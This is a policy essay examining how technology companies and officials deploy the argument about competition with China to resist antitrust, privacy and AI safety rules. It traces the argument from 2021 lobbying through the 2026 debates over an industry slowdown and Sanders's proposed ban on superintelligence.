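The campaign became more organized in 2021, when the House considered several antitrust bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the bills' dangers to national security. The association objected that a bill limiting acquisitions would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, the same complaint Lehane later made about state AI laws. It also objected that a bill requiring platforms to work with competitors' services could force the platforms to share data with foreign entities.

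Twelve former security officials then signed a letter with a similar message. They included Leon Panetta, who had run the CIA and the Pentagon, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The letter's argument could still be right, but given those ties, a legislator would have been wrong to treat it as independent confirmation of the industry's paper.

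President Biden had already rejected this reasoning that July in an executive order on competition, declaring that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home and abroad, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization." Lobbyists kept using the argument. In 2022, a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could hinder American companies in a global AI race with China.

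Before Trump returned to office, Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reported that Meta had spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, which ran ads calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group later advertised in favor of the moratorium.

The repetition alone doesn't prove bad faith, because a real rival could be relevant to all these proposals. But antitrust, privacy and AI safety rules would affect American technology in very different ways. A company that analyzed each one carefully would probably find that some mattered much more than others to competition with China, while the industry's spokespeople reached the same conclusion every time.

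The timeline is limited as evidence because AI Now selected statements that show the rhetoric spreading and did not count the occasions when companies accepted a rule. Many entries also come from officials with their own reasons for concern. The directors of the FBI and the CIA, for instance, were worried about hacking and espionage rather than defending Facebook.

### How the claim circulates

Companies make most of the breakthroughs in AI, so officials depend on them to explain what the technology can do. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as its chair and other technology executives among its members. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act. A view Schmidt had put forward in a 2017 speech had become official advice. After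 the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its former director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued the work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. A 2022 defense amendment, the Advancing American AI Act, cited the commission's recommendations.

Senators also picked up the language at hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

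AI nationalism is the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" of state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted Congress to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

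Leach concludes that industry representatives laid out this connection and senators then adopted it. The quotations show both groups making the connection, but not who made it first. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Leach also chose representative passages without counting how common each idea was, and classified Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who have warned about AI, partly as industry witnesses.

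AI nationalism was also not yet an argument against all rules. Coons wanted to promote a certain kind of AI, which could require regulation. OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in the same year. The link between national strength and few rules became much stronger after Trump took office in 2025.

Companies then quoted the officials. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House opened with Trump's January order, and Google's quoted Vance on the first page. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known.

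Agreement that the United States is in a race with China looks stronger than it is. Schmidt's commission, the president and OpenAI all describe a race, but the commission relied on technology executives and OpenAI was quoting the president, so these are not three separate judgments. Independent evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models.

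Once the government acts on the claim, more people gain a stake in it, most clearly through defense contracts. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told the House Armed Services Committee in July 2023 that the country quickest to integrate new technology into war-fighting "wins". The following month Schmidt founded White Stork, which develops AI attack drones for Ukraine. Both may have been right about the military value of AI, but the policies they recommended would also bring business to companies like theirs.

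The 2025 Action Plan increased the number of groups that benefit from the idea of a race with China. Faster permits for data centers help builders, landowners and energy suppliers as well as AI developers, and Trump's support on copyright helps any company that trains models. These groups have reason to defend the idea even if they don't care about frontier safety rules, because it brings them money or legal relief. Officials who have promised to win the race also become reluctant to admit that some of their measures were unnecessary.

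This cycle can break when policymakers aren't persuaded by the argument about China. President Biden rejected it in his competition order, and in July 2025 the Senate voted against the moratorium even though its supporters had cited competition with China.

### Interest, belief or following officials

Companies may use the China argument because it protects their profits, because they believe it, or because officials want to hear it. The explanations make different predictions, which the cases in the table help test.

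| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Companies mention China whenever a rule would cost them money | Facebook's use of it against both antitrust and privacy rules | Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies |
| Sincere belief | Companies act on the threat even at their own expense, and oppose any rule that China escapes | Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies | OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315, which Chinese developers can escape |
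| Officials lead | Companies use the language after officials ask for it and drop it with other audiences | The 2025 submissions to the White House | The 2021 antitrust campaign, which continued after Biden rejected the argument |

A company's business interests are the best guide to which rules it attacks. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz each told the White House that winning the race with China depended on something their own business needed. Someone concerned only with keeping the US ahead would be unlikely to propose a list that matched those needs so closely.

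A critic can find a hidden benefit to the company even in Anthropic's decision to turn away Chinese-owned customers. But if every costly decision is treated as secretly profitable, no evidence could count against the claim that companies act out of self-interest. How much a company gives up is a better test, and Anthropic gave up enough to suggest that belief in the security argument played some part.

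Schmidt's motives are harder to judge. Schmidt has warned about China since 2017, long before founding a drone company, which suggests the concern is sincere. But someone who followed the evidence closely might have become less alarmed when China failed to catch up by 2020. In 2022, Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project still described the United States as "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its position.

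Officials influenced the tone of companies' submissions in 2025 when they asked the public how to sustain American dominance. Platformer found the word "safety" only once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. Even Anthropic used it only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic argued for testing by reporting that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, which Platformer compared to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Anthropic was already concerned about dangerous models, but it presented that concern differently depending on the audience.

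The audience also mattered in 2024. Responsible Statecraft noted that opponents of SB 1047 often used ordinary economic arguments, while national security arguments seemed especially powerful in Washington. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, told the magazine that experienced lobbyists were talking about China "because it works". His remark fits equally well with companies pursuing their own interests and with officials favoring security arguments, since a lobbyist who wants something will use whatever argument officials reward.

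Abiri combines the explanations, arguing that the idea survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability, politicians prefer simple stories, and the public is inclined to see competition everywhere. The polls support the last point only weakly.

### When company leaders asked to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers stopped asking for speed. On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together so that safety work could catch up. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

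Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Trump also attacked the people raising the alarm, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

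Trump became more insistent after frontier developers changed their minds, which suggests that officials were not only repeating what the developers told them. By 2026, at least, the president did not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for the view. He may have learned it from the industry earlier, or reached it independently through a general belief in American dominance and economic growth.

Company interests were still present, however. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang's company sold chips to most of the developers proposing to slow down, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. The test therefore rules out the simple explanation that frontier developers control officials, but officials may have been listening to other companies.

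David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, applied the self-interest explanation to Amodei. He suspected "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hold back newer rivals, and added that developers feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He took the request as a sign of a hoax, but it could equally suggest that the leaders were sincere, since companies acting only from self-interest would be unlikely to ask for rules that could ruin them.

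Superville and Tang report that Sacks also told the developers they could slow down without the government. If they didn't want superintelligence to exist, he said, they could agree among themselves not to create it. This is hard to reconcile with the China argument, because a voluntary halt would shorten the American lead as much as a compulsory one. Someone who thought that lead was vital to national security should have urged the companies not to stop. Sacks's reply makes more sense if he objected to regulation than if he feared delay.

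The episode also shows that a company's leaders can work toward different goals. Altman supported a slowdown while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to a super PAC that had promised to oppose policies that help China. There may be no single answer to whether "OpenAI" believes the China argument.

The cases suggest that companies' interests mostly determine which rules they oppose, while officials influence how companies phrase their objections. Both can be true even if the companies sincerely believe their arguments. An executive who profits from a belief has little reason to question it, and an investor who already fears China is more likely to put money into companies that promise to beat it. People can also have selfish reasons for saying something true, so this evidence doesn't settle whether a particular rule would cause the United States to lose its lead.

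### Why a pause looks like surrender

The China argument is stronger against a halt than against a disclosure law, because a country that halts alone loses about a month of its lead for every month the halt lasts. After the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that stopping would help China. Sankar was troubled that Chinese models had to display socialist characteristics and might set the standard for the rest of the world. He treated China's regulation of AI as part of the threat, whereas companies usually complain that Chinese developers face too little regulation.

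The security frame can turn the dangers of AI into reasons to develop it faster. Superville and Tang report that Trump thought winning the race would help address the risks. On that view, more alarming news about AI makes winning more urgent. This reasoning works if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with AI, but not if it is losing control of the system, because the winning country would be the first to face that danger.

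The belief that AI development is inevitable has a similar effect. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the 2023–2024 hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush. Leach finds it contradictory that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also so fragile that regulation could stall it. The two claims can both be true if AI as a whole is unstoppable and only American leadership is fragile. The argument about competition with China combines them by assuming that someone will build the technology anyway, so the only choice left is who does it. This leaves out the question of whether the two governments could agree to stop.

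Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to bring that question back. On September 3, 2026, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

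ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, responded the same day in a statement (ITIF, 2026). He said the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" because China would not stop when the United States did, and that a decisive Chinese lead would damage American security without eliminating the underlying risks. Much of the statement was about other losses, such as slower medical research and higher costs for families, and Castro described many of the worst dangers as speculative.

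The objection has force because the bill does not make the American pause wait for China to agree. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* commits the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. If talks failed, the United States would have to keep its own ban or repeal it after losing months or years. A bill that took effect only once both countries could verify each other's compliance would avoid that problem, but it would not reduce the risk in the meantime.

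Castro did not discuss the proposed agreement. The claim that China won't stop "simply because the United States does" is probably right, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a deal in which both countries stopped. An American halt would also remove the risk from American systems, which are the most advanced and may be the first to become dangerous. Castro is right only that the risk from Chinese systems would remain.

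Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. It shows that bitter rivals can limit weapons when they can check compliance. But Reagan had not disarmed first, so the precedent supports a joint halt better than a halt by the United States alone.

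Talking to Chinese experts can itself bring accusations of helping China. When Sanders planned a Capitol Hill event on AI risk and international cooperation, Fox News reported a backlash over two participants with links to China's science ministry. The previous spring, Townhall had published an opinion article titled *How Bernie Sanders Wins the AI Race — for China* (2026). Such accusations put supporters of a halt in a difficult position, because critics reject a halt on the grounds that China won't join, and supporters can only find out whether it would by talking to people there.

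Some employees of the companies in the supposed race endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Their support undercuts the idea that only people who want America to lose would favor a halt, though a few employees can't represent a whole workforce.

### Security as a reason to stop

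Advocates of restraint use security language too. Sanders and Casar proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for violators and compared them to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argue for an international halt, partly because unrestrained development could destabilize relations between states. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

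In these proposals, the threat is the technology, and China is a necessary partner. This framing is closer to the original theory of securitization than the China argument is, because the emergency would give governments more power over companies. It also carries the usual dangers of an emergency, since someone who believes human survival is at stake may accept a badly designed ban as readily as someone who fears Beijing accepts having no rules.

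The government has already used security powers to restrict AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Garekar reports that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and relied on export-control law because the country had no AI safety law. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

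The Trump administration opposed a general slowdown, but it halted two of the country's most advanced models for a couple of weeks. The same month, Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Review was therefore voluntary for most developers, but officials could still act against a single company when they saw a security threat.

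That discretion allowed a quick response but also invited suspicion. In an article for The National titled *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, Combs (2026) reported that the restrictions had surprised analysts and technology experts. Officials may have had good reason to worry about the models, but without a published standard that applied to every developer, outsiders had little way to tell whether officials would have treated a competitor's model the same way.

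By November, Trump was willing to discuss AI limits with China, the rival he had cited as a reason to oppose them. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, jacquesthibs reports. A president can present joint guardrails with China as a bargain between powers, which is politically much easier than defending a rule that binds only Americans.
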